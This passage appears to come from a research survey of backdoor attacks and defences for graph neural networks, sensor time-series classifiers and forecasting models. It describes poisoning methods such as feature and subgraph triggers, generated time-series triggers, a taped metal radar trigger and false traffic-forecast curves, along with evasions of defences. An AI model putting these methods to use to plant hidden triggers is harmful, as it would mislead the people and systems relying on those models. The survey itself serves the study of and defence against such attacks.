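| Pubmed | 0.03% | 1.6% | 95.9% |
| Flickr | 0% | 9.8% | 85.7% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0% | 0.02% | 61.5% |

On Cora and Pubmed, the PRAETORIAN study used a quarter as many poisoned nodes as the other two studies, which may have made them harder to find. But all three used the same number on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, so the difference in results must have other causes too, such as how the researchers tuned the attack. Each study also found that its own defence worked best.

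### Finding the edge that decides a prediction

RIGBD has to retrain the model. E-SAGE, a defence by Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, checks each node when the model is in use and needs no clean data. It measures how much each edge contributes to the prediction with a method called integrated gradients:

importance of edge i = ∫ ∂F/∂eᵢ dα, for α from 0 to 1

F is the model's output and eᵢ is the strength of edge i. The method raises the strength of all the edges together from 0 to 1 and adds up how much each edge changes the output along the way. When a node has a trigger, the edge connecting the trigger to the node usually scores far higher than the others.

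E-SAGE deletes a node's most important edge if its score exceeds a threshold, then recalculates the scores, because one trigger edge can hide the importance of another. The threshold falls from about 0.78 for a node with one edge to 0.45 for a node with ten, since each ordinary edge matters more when the node has few. A node with four edges can lose only one, so if an attacker attached two separate triggers to it, one would remain.

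E-SAGE cut the success rate of the UGBA attack from 80.1% to 6.1% on Cora, from 93.2% to 6.4% on Pubmed and from 97.6% to 0.1% on Flickr. The accuracy figures under attack appear to come from triggered nodes, and they suggest that most of these nodes got their correct labels back. On Cora, for example, accuracy rose from 15% to 80%. E-SAGE lowered the accuracy of a clean model from 82.9% to 77.7% on Cora but did not lower it on Pubmed or Flickr.

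Yuan and colleagues did not test DPGBA, and their method is slow. After they simplified each node's surroundings, a check took 0.73 seconds on Flickr and 2.43 seconds on OGB-arxiv. If these times are for one node, checking 17,000 nodes of OGB-arxiv would take more than 11 hours.

### Triggers that leave the edges alone

An attacker who controls an account may be able to edit its profile without creating new accounts or links. *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes an early attack of this kind, which changes some of a node's features. It succeeded more than 84% of the time on Cora and 95% on Citeseer, another citation dataset. The attack worked even when the researchers changed only the features that matter least to the node's normal prediction, which a defender is less likely to check.

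*A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) builds its trigger from the feature values of nodes in the target class. The highest values worked best and the lowest usually worked worst.

SPEAR (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also changes node features and leaves the graph's structure intact. When Pan and Chen reproduced the attack, they let it change 2% of a node's features or five features, whichever was more. This came to about 29 of 1,443 features on Cora and five of 128 on OGB-arxiv.

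| Dataset | SPEAR, no defence | Prune | Outlier detection | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 62.3% |
| Pubmed | 92.8% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Flickr | 100% | 95.9% | 90.4% | 100% |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.6% | 98.9% | 72.6% | 96.6% |

RIGBD does badly against SPEAR because the trigger is in the node itself, so dropping edges doesn't remove it. Pan and Chen confirmed that dropping edges changed the predictions for poisoned nodes no more than those for clean ones.

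### Triggers for different training methods

The attacks above assume that the victim trains a supervised model on labelled nodes. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, Liu and Li (2025) note that someone who downloads a poisoned graph might instead use contrastive learning or prompt learning. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels to produce similar representations for altered copies of the same graph. Prompt learning keeps a pre-trained network fixed and learns small additions to its input. On Pubmed, UGBA's success rate fell from 92.5% with a supervised model to 38.2% with a prompt-learning method, and DPGBA's fell from 92.6% to 19.6%.

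In the CP-GBA attack, the attacker cuts small subgraphs out of the real graph around nodes of the target class, groups similar ones and keeps a representative of each group. The attacker then adjusts these subgraphs while training prompts, with a penalty for dissimilar connected nodes like the one in UGBA. The adjusted subgraphs serve as triggers, and each target node gets the one that most resembles it. A pool of 20 triggers was enough on Cora, and making each trigger larger than five nodes brought little benefit.

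The table shows average success rates over the three training methods.

| Dataset | UGBA | UGBA after RIGBD | CP-GBA | CP-GBA after RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 63% | 21% | 96% | 89% |
| Pubmed | 70% | 39% | 96% | 90% |
| Facebook | 65% | 47% | 94% | 88% |
| OGB-arxiv | 70% | 42% | 92% | 91% |

Some of the victim models were poor even without an attack. The prompt-learning model in the Pubmed comparison classified only 43.3% of clean nodes correctly, with three classes to choose from. People are unlikely to use such a model, so a successful attack on it is weaker evidence of danger than a successful attack on an accurate one. Liu and Li also offer a proof that a suitable trigger exists for any task, but this doesn't guarantee that an attacker can find it.

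### Too predictable or too influential

PRAETORIAN is a defence based on the fact that a trigger must have enough influence to outweigh a node's ordinary neighbours. An attacker can get that influence from many trigger nodes that each contribute a little or from a few that contribute a lot, and PRAETORIAN has a test for each case.

The first test measures internal correlation, which is how easily a node's features can be predicted from its neighbours. A network hides a node's features, rebuilds them from the surrounding graph and gives the node the score

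1 / (1 − similarity)³

where the similarity is between the real and rebuilt features. A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, while 0.9 gives 1,000. Trigger nodes often score highly because they repeat a pattern that the network can memorise. Outlier detection does the opposite and flags nodes that are hard to rebuild, which is why triggers that look ordinary can get past it.

The second test measures external influence. It hides one node's features from a trained classifier and calculates how much the predictions for the node's neighbours change on average.

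PRAETORIAN combines the two scores and spreads them to nearby nodes, so a suspicious trigger also raises the score of the node it is attached to. It ranks the labelled nodes, cuts the list at the largest gap between consecutive scores and looks for groups of at least five with the same label. Finally, it removes the suspicious nodes from the normal training data and separately trains the model not to give them the target label.

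Yang and colleagues tested it on the random subgraph attack, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, with the four standard datasets. The averages over all 16 combinations were:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 67.9% |
| GNNGuard | 35.1% | 66.4% |
| Outlier detection | 53.2% | 65.4% |
| RIGBD | 55.4% | 66.4% |
| Prune | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| PRAETORIAN | 0.55% | 68.8% |

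Models trained on clean graphs averaged 69.5%. GNNGuard is a general defence that gives less weight to suspicious edges. The comparison is somewhat unfair to outlier detection and Prune, because the researchers applied them only during training, although both can also remove triggers when the model is in use.

Both of PRAETORIAN's tests were necessary. On OGB-arxiv, GTA still succeeded 96% of the time when PRAETORIAN tested only internal correlation, and UGBA succeeded 99% of the time when PRAETORIAN tested only external influence. The final training stage also mattered, because deleting the flagged nodes and retraining normally left an average attack success rate of 66%. On graphs without an attack, the defence wrongly flagged at most 3.2 nodes on average.

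### Attackers who know about PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues also tried five attacks designed to evade their defence:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Result after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| One-node clean-label | Uses a single trigger node and poisons only nodes that already have the target label | At most 18.1% success |
| Random disruption | Adds noise to many trigger nodes and poisons more nodes | At least 80% success in some settings |
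| White-box | Optimises the trigger against the defence itself | 0% with full knowledge of the defence, 3.0% with partial knowledge |
| Asymmetric | Uses weak triggers in training and strong ones later | 0% success |
| Multi-target | Uses several target labels | 0% for DPGBA, 2.2% for UGBA |

In the one-node attack, the first test can't find a pattern across trigger nodes because there is only one, and removing the trigger barely changes the prediction for a node that already belongs to the target class. The hardest case was a version of DPGBA on Cora with ten poisoned nodes. PRAETORIAN found only 26% of the trigger nodes and reduced the attack's success rate from 53.7% to 18.1%. When the attacker poisoned 40 nodes instead, PRAETORIAN found 60% of the triggers and reduced the success rate to 0.4%.

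Random disruption worked best, but the attacker had to add many noisy nodes to the graph. Someone who can create thousands of fake accounts may accept that requirement. Clean accuracy usually fell, but in some settings it barely changed, so a defender couldn't rely on a drop in accuracy as a warning.

### Comparing a node with its neighbourhood

All the attacks on PRAETORIAN add nodes to the graph, so they don't show how it would handle SPEAR. Pan and Chen designed their own defence, CoGBD, for both kinds of trigger. It relies on feature-based homophily, which is the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

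H(v) = sim(x(v), combined features of v's neighbours)

Attaching unusual neighbours lowers H, and so does changing the node's own features. The averages on OGB-arxiv were:

| Attack | Clean nodes | Poisoned target nodes | Trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.83 | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| UGBA | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| SPEAR | 0.81 | 0.09 | None |

DPGBA's trigger nodes look normal for the graph as a whole but don't fit in where the attacker puts them. UGBA's do fit their surroundings, so H barely separates them from clean nodes. H can also be similar for target nodes and clean nodes. On Flickr, it averaged 0.31 for SPEAR's targets and 0.32 for clean nodes.

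CoGBD therefore uses more than this one measure. It trains a network to rebuild each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, and gives node v the error

‖x − x̂‖² + a · ‖m − m̂‖² + b · ‖x − m̂‖²

Here x and m are the features of the node and its neighbourhood, x̂ and m̂ are the rebuilt versions, and a and b are weights. The last term is large when a node doesn't match its neighbourhood. Without this term in the defence, UGBA succeeded 54% of the time on OGB-arxiv and DPGBA succeeded 79% of the time.

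CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes and trains the model not to give suspected target nodes their current labels. On OGB-arxiv, 3% of the training graph is about 4,100 nodes, but the attacks poison or add only about 2,260, so at least 45% of the flagged nodes must be clean. CoGBD limits the damage from wrongly flagging clean nodes by weighting each node in training according to its error. Without these weights, clean accuracy under the GTA attack fell from 65.1% to 60.5%.

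CoGBD reduced SPEAR's success rate to 7.3% on Pubmed and to zero on the other three datasets. GTA, UGBA and DPGBA succeeded at most 2.9% of the time against it. In the 16 tests, clean accuracy was at most one percentage point below an undefended model's and was often higher.

Pan and Chen tested CoGBD against existing attacks, none of which was designed to evade it. UGBA makes triggers resemble their neighbours and DPGBA makes them resemble the graph as a whole, so an obvious next attack would combine the two constraints. This would limit the choice of trigger features, and the attack might need more poisoned nodes to succeed, which would make it easier to detect with RIGBD and PRAETORIAN.

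## Backdoors in models that classify sensor and other time series

A gesture recogniser that uses an accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in speed, classifies gestures from numbers alone. In UWave, a common test dataset, each gesture consists of 315 readings along each of three axes, and the model assigns these 945 numbers to one of eight gestures. In ECG5000, each heartbeat is a row of 140 voltage readings, which the model sorts into one of five types.

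People are poor judges of sensor data, as they are of traffic counts. A cardiologist can read a heartbeat trace, but few people could identify a gesture from three wavy lines of motion-sensor data. Real traces also contain bumps from loose sensors and shaky hands, so an odd bump isn't evidence of an attack.

Short series make it harder to hide a trigger from software. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, about 22 times as many as a heartbeat in ECG5000. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* that a fixed pattern is more noticeable when so few readings surround it.

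### A fixed wave

The simplest trigger is a spike or wave with the same shape in every poisoned series. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on forecasting models, describes an early attack called BackTransfer, which used triangular waves and false labels to put backdoors into pre-trained classifiers. The backdoors carried over when the models were adapted to new tasks.

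A convolutional network can detect such a wave with a single filter, a short list of weights that slides along the series. Suppose the wave is 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and the weights are −0.8, 0.2, 1.2, 0.2, −0.8. Multiplying each reading by its weight and adding the results gives 2.8 for the wave, but zero for any flat stretch or steady rise. The model then only needs to map a high output from this filter to the attacker's label.

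The repetition also helps a defender. If clean readings vary by about 1 unit at each moment, the average of 100 series varies by only about 0.1. A bump of 0.5 at the same place in all of them would stand out in the average, and the defender could subtract it from every series.

### TimeTrojan

*Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification*, which introduced TimeTrojan, starts from the observation that most triggers borrowed from other kinds of data fail on time series. As Xiang and colleagues describe the method, the attacker first finds the moments that most affect the model's score for the target label, then uses differential evolution to search for the best changes at those moments. Differential evolution starts with many candidate triggers, mixes them and keeps the ones that work better.

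*Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022) reports tests on six types of network and six datasets. In most cases, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy did not fall.

Three of TimeTrojan's designers later helped retest it, with less favourable results. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, measured an average success rate of 95.7% on RacketSports, a smartwatch dataset, but clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 76.1%. For one network, the search took 34 hours to produce triggers for the 352 training series in UWave, or almost six minutes for each.

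### A different trigger for each series

Jiang and colleagues replaced the search with a generator, a small network that reads a series and immediately produces a trigger for it. The poisoned series is

G(x) = x + g(x), with no change larger than 0.1 · (max x − min x)

where x is the original series and g(x) is the trigger. The limit is therefore 10% of the distance between the highest and lowest readings. In this invented example, that distance is 2.5, so no reading may change by more than 0.25:

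| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Fixed trigger at the start | 2.00 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Generated trigger | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.10 | 2.06 | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.08 |

The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together:

1. Train the classifier on clean data for 20 passes, and choose 10% of the series at random.
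2. Train the generator to make the classifier give those series the target label.
3. Add triggered copies of those series to the clean data, with the target label, and train the classifier on everything.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 500 passes.

The classifier learns to respond to the triggers while the generator learns which triggers work. The training procedure doesn't reward realism, although Jiang and colleagues say that the generator makes realistic series. Only the 10% limit keeps the changes small. On average, the triggers changed the readings by about 2% of the range.

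The researchers compared this attack with three simpler triggers. The first replaces the first 5% of the readings with values that alternate between the series' highest and lowest. The second puts the same pattern over peaks or troughs. The third adds a hum, at 10% of the range, like the one that mains electricity leaves in heart recordings. The poisoning rate was 10% throughout. The table shows averages over 13 datasets and three types of network.

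| Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern at the start | 52% | 6.0 points |
| Fixed pattern over peaks or troughs | 54% | 8.5 points |
| Mains hum | 74% | 5.4 points |
| Generated, attacker only poisons data | 82% | 4.9 points |
| Generated, attacker controls training | 99% | 2.4 points |

The generator's advantage over a simple hum is therefore eight percentage points for an attacker who can only poison data, though its triggers are also much smaller. Such an attacker doesn't need to train a new generator for every dataset, because one trained on ten other datasets had success rates at most four points lower than the specialised generators.

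The results don't show how much of the attack's success comes from the backdoor. A small change designed for one series can sometimes fool a clean model too, and the paper gives no success rate for the generated triggers on clean models. The generator also needs the complete series before it can compute a trigger, so it doesn't suit an attacker who has to falsify readings as they come in.

### Matching the model's sensitivity

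Huang and colleagues looked for a reason why many triggers work poorly. Any series is a sum of slow and fast waves, and they suspected that triggers often change waves the model barely uses. To test this, they computed a sensitivity profile, similar to the map behind the audio trigger that stays below the background noise:

S(k) = average of L(f(x + λu(k)), y) − L(f(x), y)

Here u(k) is a wave that repeats k times over the series, λ is its strength, and L is the loss for the correct label y. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, were most sensitive to slow waves, while convolutional networks and networks with attention were more sensitive to faster ones. The triggers that Huang and colleagues examined on a recurrent network mostly changed medium and fast waves rather than the slow waves to which such networks were most sensitive.

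For each series, their attack, FreqBack, computes a small trigger that produces the target label and resembles the sensitivity profile. The attacker must control training, and half the training examples in the tests contained a trigger. With one target label, FreqBack had an average success rate of 99.3% on eight datasets and lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. Under the same conditions, the generator by Jiang and colleagues succeeded 95.6% of the time but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 percentage points.

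FreqBack's lead was much larger, 96% to 34%, when each series had its own randomly chosen wrong label. This comparison is less informative because the generator's input doesn't indicate the target label.

The sensitivity profile also seems to contribute little to these results. When Huang and colleagues left it out and only optimised the trigger, the average success rate on seven datasets fell by 0.6 points and clean accuracy by 0.9. FreqBack's main practical advantage over TimeTrojan is speed. It took 19 seconds on the UWave training series, compared with 34 hours for TimeTrojan.

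### A backdoor without the training data

*TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has a finished model but knows nothing about its training data, since hospitals and banks rarely share their data. The attacker uses a simple trigger because computing a new one for every input could expose them.

The attacker starts with an unrelated dataset, for example of earthquakes when the model classifies heartbeats. They stretch or shorten its series to the right length and alter each one until the model assigns it to a chosen class, repeating this for every class. The results needn't look like heartbeats, but they exercise all parts of the model. The attacker records the model's output scores for them, makes a triggered copy of each, and trains the model further with the loss

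difference from the recorded scores + loss for the target label on triggered copies

The first term is meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour. The attacker also freezes the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network using averages from the original data. Without this step, the attack's success rate against one network on ECG5000 fell from 100% to about 20%.

Across eight datasets and four types of network, attacks that used a fixed pattern as the trigger succeeded 86.3% of the time on average, and average clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. These averages include some failures. One network's clean accuracy on the TwoPatterns dataset fell from 100% to 25.9% with every trigger, while the attack success rate was always 100%. The network probably gave every series the target label, with or without the trigger.

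Fixed patterns did better here than mains hum, which averaged about 67%. Jiang and colleagues found the reverse. Dong and colleagues suggest that replacing a stretch of readings changes the mix of frequencies more than adding a faint hum does. The amount of poison may also matter, since their training data had a triggered copy of every series, compared with one in ten in the earlier study. Fixed triggers can work, but they may be harder to learn from a few poisoned examples.

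### A piece of metal in front of a radar

Some time series are easy to change at their source. Xiang and colleagues describe BPoET, an attack on software that classifies encrypted network traffic, which adds padding to data packets as its trigger. To change a sensor's data at the source, an attacker has to change what the sensor measures.

Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, put a backdoor in a model that recognises hand gestures from radar images. Each image shows how strongly objects reflect the radar's radio waves at each distance and angle, and each gesture is a series of 32 images. The trigger is a square of aluminium, two or four inches wide, that the attacker tapes to their body.

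The attacker contributes recordings to the training data but can't touch the model, although they know its design and train a copy of it. They use the copy in two ways:

- To find the images that matter most, they compare the copy's predictions with and without each image. They then replace the eight most important images in a training recording with ones that show the reflector.
- To find the best place for the reflector, they simulate the radar's view of a body with metal at different points. They look for a position that strongly changes what the model detects but barely changes the image. Since nobody can move the metal between images, they settle on one position for the whole gesture.

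The researchers trained the model on 8,640 recordings of three people making six gestures in a hallway, and it was 99.4% accurate. They then tested the attack in a classroom, aiming to make the model mistake one gesture for another.

| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Best images and best position | 84% |
| Same, with the reflector under clothing | 82% |
| Best images, reflector on the leg or another poor position | 66% |
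| First eight images, best position | 57% |
| First eight images, poor position | 48% |

Clothing made almost no difference because the radar's waves pass through fabric. The size of the reflector didn't matter much either. The attack worked best between gestures with similar paths, such as "push" and "pull". Turning a "push" into a "right swipe" or an anticlockwise turn was harder, with success rates above 60% and 70%. Clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to between about 90% and 95%.

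This is good evidence that a physical trigger can work, since a person wore it in a room that was not in the training data. But the injection rate was 40%, and it is unclear from the paper whether this is a share of all the recordings or only of those of the attacked gesture. Either would be a lot for an attacker who is supposed to contribute only a small part of the data. The poisoned images and the test recordings also came from the same set of performances, which probably made the trigger easier to recognise.

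People could also activate the backdoor by accident. Bi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a metal credit card as the trigger, but they give no false-positive rate for people who happen to carry one. They expect the method to work on other wireless systems, though they tested only this radar.

The attacks that edit files are harder to perform on a wearable sensor. A person might be able to reproduce a fixed pattern by jerking their wrist at the right moment, but nobody could move precisely enough to add a generated trigger that changes each reading by about 2%. Mains hum occurs naturally, so a backdoor triggered by it would also activate in many ordinary recordings.

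### Attempts to remove the backdoors

Jiang and colleagues tested three defences from image research. Finding a trigger with Neural Cleanse and training the model to ignore it almost completely removed the fixed patterns, but lowered the success rate of the generated triggers by at most 5.4 points. Fine-pruning lowered that rate by at most 7.9 points, and pruning the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances lowered it by at most 9.1 points.

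Huang and colleagues also pruned 30% of the neurons when they tested fine-pruning, but got a very different result. The generated triggers then succeeded only 37–65% of the time, depending on the dataset, while FreqBack still succeeded 59–95% of the time. The two studies used different networks and amounts of poison, so it is unclear which result is more typical. Fine-pruning also lowered the clean accuracy of FreqBack's models by about 11 points on average, and from 77.5% to 51.1% on UWave.

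Knowing how FreqBack works helped the researchers find its target label but not remove the backdoor. Ordinary Neural Cleanse identified the right label in three of 15 models. When the researchers made it look for triggers that match the sensitivity profile, it identified the right label in ten. They then trained those ten models to ignore the reconstructed triggers, but the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in five of them. It failed completely in one, whose clean accuracy had dropped to 31.8%.

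Dong and colleagues tried a defence that flags as suspect the 5% of series that produce the strongest responses in the network's last layers. It trains the model to unlearn the labels of those series while it continues to learn from the rest.

| Dataset | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 74.9%, 15.1% | 93.6%, 93.1% |
| TwoPatterns | 48.6%, 2.5% | 86.1%, 93.6% |
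| Coffee | 76.9%, 29.5% | 83.9%, 54.2% |
| BirdChicken | 93.3%, 53.3% | 70.8%, 70.0% |

The defence did worst on the two smallest datasets, where 5% is only one or two series. It also needs triggered examples in the defender's data, and in these tests they made up 10% of it. Someone who downloads a model altered by TrojanTime would normally have none, because that attack doesn't involve their data.

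Xiang and colleagues mention another defence, E2ABL, which adds a second output to the network to detect poisoned examples and correct their labels during training. They describe it as particularly useful against frequency-based attacks.

Bi and colleagues propose defending the radar with a detector for metal reflectors or with extra training on correctly labeled recordings that show a reflector, but they tested neither. The extra training would be cheap to try, since the metal costs a few dollars, but it only helps if the developer guesses what kind of object the attacker will use.

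Smoothing is a more general option, but neither Jiang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested it. Replacing each reading with the average of itself and its two neighbours turns a spike of 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and leaves a steady rise unchanged. Smoothing should therefore weaken fast triggers, such as FreqBack's triggers for convolutional networks, more than its slow triggers for recurrent networks. A filter tuned to the mains frequency would probably remove the hum trigger, and engineers already use such filters to clean up heart recordings.

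## Backdoors in forecasting models

An attack on a forecasting model has to produce a false curve, rather than a wrong label as in a time-series classifier. For example, it could add a temporary rise to a traffic forecast, making a quiet road look congested. Lin and colleagues point out that several countries use traffic forecasts to time their traffic lights, so a false rise could cause real congestion.

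### Numbering the steps

Suppose a model reads a road sensor's last 12 counts, one every five minutes, and predicts the next 12. It makes its forecast at the end of step 12. The attacker wants a bulge in the forecast for steps 13 to 19 whenever a certain wobble appears in steps 9 to 12. To teach the model this link, they alter stretches of the training history, as in this invented example:

| Step | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
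|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real count | 60 | 61 | 58 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 54 | 52 | 51 |
| Altered history | 60 | 64 | 55 | 66 | 55 | 64 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 72 | 68 | 64 |

The trigger and the target pattern are both offsets from the last unaltered count, 60. The trigger's offsets are 4, −5, 6 and −5, and the target pattern's are 4, 8, 12, 16, 12, 8 and 4.

When the model is in use, the attacker can't change a count that the sensor has already sent, so they must have the false value for step 9 ready by the end of step 8. They must also start inserting the trigger four steps, or 20 minutes, before the forecast they want to change. The attacker inserts only the trigger, which causes the model to predict the false values that follow.

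The model makes a new forecast every five minutes, and the trigger stays in its input for a while. At the end of step 13, only six of the seven pattern steps are still to come. Lin and colleagues therefore weight each training window whose input contains the whole trigger by the share of the pattern still to come, so the weight falls from 1 to 6/7, 5/7 and so on. All other windows get a weight of zero. However, the count at step 13 is the attacker's 64 in the altered training history, but it would be the real 55 in live use. Later forecasts may therefore drift back towards the true values unless the attacker keeps falsifying counts.

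### How BackTime builds its trigger

In Lin and colleagues' BackTime attack, the attacker picks the sensors and the curve, and the method determines when to poison and what trigger to use. To find the most vulnerable time steps, the researchers sorted the steps of a traffic dataset into ten groups by how badly a clean model forecast them, then poisoned one group at a time with the same simple trigger. The trigger worked best on the steps with the least accurate forecasts, so BackTime poisons those.

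The trigger generator uses links between sensors, because a trigger that works on one sensor is likely to work on similar ones. It reduces each sensor's whole history to its 200 slowest waves, and a small network turns these into a list of numbers z. The strength of the link between sensors i and j is

A(i, j) = cosine similarity of z(i) and z(j)

A graph neural network then reads the six steps before the trigger on all the chosen sensors, combines them according to these links and produces a raw trigger ĝ. The final trigger is

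g = Δ · tanh(ĝ)

The function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, and Δ is a fifth of the data's standard deviation. Without this limit, the generator kept making its triggers larger, probably because models learn large jumps more easily. A further penalty pushes the trigger's values to sum to about zero, so that the trigger fluctuates like ordinary noise. In the example above, the generator would read steps 3 to 8, so the attacker would have all four false values before step 9.

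As in the graph attack GTA, the optimisation has two levels, because the best trigger depends on the model, which is itself trained with the trigger. Lin and colleagues approximate the solution with a substitute forecasting model. They first train the substitute alone until it forecasts reasonably well. They then alternate between training it on the poisoned data and adjusting the generator to bring the substitute's forecasts closer to the target pattern.

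### Measuring success by distance

Lin and colleagues measure mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between two curves, instead of an attack success rate. A successful attack keeps this error small both between clean forecasts and what actually happened, and between triggered forecasts and the target pattern.

Experiments with BackTime used three sets of traffic counts from California (PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08), a weather dataset and ETTm1, which records the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers. The models used 12 time steps to predict the next 12, with a trigger of four steps and a target pattern of seven. The poisoning rate was 3% of time steps, in 30% of the variables. This rate understates the amount of altered data, because the trigger and pattern together add 11 false readings to each affected variable for every poisoned time step. Up to a third of the training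 period and about 10% of all readings could be affected.

The table shows averages over three forecasting models, TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer. The last column gives the best result among three simpler triggers: random noise, real readings that came before a similar curve, and the output of a model that forecasts backwards from the pattern.

| Dataset | Clean model, gap to real future | Clean model, gap to pattern | BackTime, gap to real future | BackTime, gap to pattern | Best simpler trigger, gap to pattern |
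|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.3 | 35.6 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 21.1 |
| PEMS04 | 24.3 | 46.8 | 22.6 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| PEMS08 | 19.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 | 21.5 | 24.5 |
| Weather | 12.8 | 94.4 | 8.4 | 15.5 | 23.8 |
| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 2.58 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.53 |

On PEMS03, the backdoored models followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as they forecast real traffic. The advantage of BackTime's generator over simpler triggers depended on the model. On FEDformer, which also served as the substitute, the gap between forecast and pattern on PEMS03 was 15.7 with random noise and 14.1 with BackTime. On TimesNet, random noise had no effect, while BackTime reduced the gap from 28.6 to 20.8.

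Two anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD, could hardly find the altered stretches. They scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5.

### Patterns that start later

BackTime's pattern always starts right after the trigger, at the same moment on every sensor. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called TDBA that removes both restrictions. In the paper's example, an attacker acts at about 18:00 and wants false congestion to appear on the side roads half an hour after the trigger, on the main road after an hour, and near metro stations after two and a half hours.

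The generator needs to know where each sensor's pattern should start, so TDBA gives it a set of weights for the possible starting positions d:

weight(d) = exp(−(d − Δt)² / 2) / Z

Δt is the chosen delay in steps, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. For a delay of two steps, the weights for positions 0 to 5 are 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24, 0.05 and 0.00. The smooth peak lets the generator learn gradually how the trigger should change with the delay. A separate loss term penalises changes to the rest of the forecast.

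The tests used the same window lengths, poisoning rate and forecasting models as BackTime, with a random delay for each attacked variable. The table shows the average gap between the forecast and the pattern at the attacked positions for two versions of TDBA, one that uses BackTime's graph-based generator and one that forecasts backwards from the desired future.

| Dataset | BackTime | TDBA, graph-based | TDBA, backwards |
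|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 22.0 | 17.2 | 19.7 |
| PEMS04 | 30.8 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| PEMS08 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 17.8 |
| Weather | 23.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| ETTh1 (hourly transformer data) | 2.74 | 2.90 | 2.22 |

BackTime was at a disadvantage because each of its generators was trained for one fixed delay and then tested on a mixture of delays. The position weights do matter for TDBA, though. When Liu and colleagues removed them in one test, the gap grew from 18.3 to 35.3 for the backwards version and from 16.9 to 30.6 for the graph-based version.

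The experiments test shorter delays than those in the rush-hour example. A seven-step pattern can start at most five steps late and still fit into a 12-step forecast, and five steps is 25 minutes in the traffic data. Liu and colleagues note that each training run supports only one target pattern and that the attack transfers poorly between kinds of data.

### From 12 steps to 720

A trigger's influence fades over a long forecast, and a few poisoned windows are easily diluted by thousands of clean steps. BadTime, by Xiang and colleagues, addresses both problems but assumes a more powerful attacker. The victim sends its data and model design for training to an outside company that the attacker controls. The attacker can change the data and the training procedure but not the model's architecture, which the victim can inspect.

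BadTime makes four choices before training:

1. It poisons a mixture of windows, 30% whose real future already resembles the target pattern and 70% whose future looks very different. With only one kind, the model may link the pattern to features those windows share instead of to the trigger.
2. It places the trigger on the variables that most influence the target variable, according to a graph network's attention weights.
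3. It times each piece of the trigger to match the delay between the two variables. Temperature, for example, can affect electricity demand several hours later.
4. It starts from real readings that came before a curve like the target, and then adjusts them during training.

For the third choice, BadTime tries delays of up to 50 steps and keeps the one with the highest correlation between the two variables. If the best delay is 20 steps and the model reads steps 1 to 96, BadTime puts a 14-step piece of the trigger in steps 77 to 90. The trigger is the same for every input, so the attacker can prepare it in advance. But on hourly data, the attacker may have to start inserting it two days before the forecast.

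The training loss has separate terms for clean windows, the target variable in poisoned windows, and the other variables in poisoned windows, so the attacker can give the few backdoor examples more weight without disturbing the rest.

Xiang and colleagues tested six forecasting models on seven datasets. They poisoned 10% of windows, put the trigger in two variables and targeted one. With a horizon of 96 steps, the average gap between the forecast and the target pattern was 0.288 for BadTime and 0.673 for BackTime. Averaging their results for clean models myself, I got a gap of 0.725, so BackTime barely worked. BadTime increased the error on clean inputs by only 0.7% on average. The next table shows longer horizons for TimesNet on ETTh1. The data are rescaled, so these gaps aren't comparable with those for traffic.

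| Forecast horizon | Clean model, gap to pattern | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 steps | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 steps | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 steps | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

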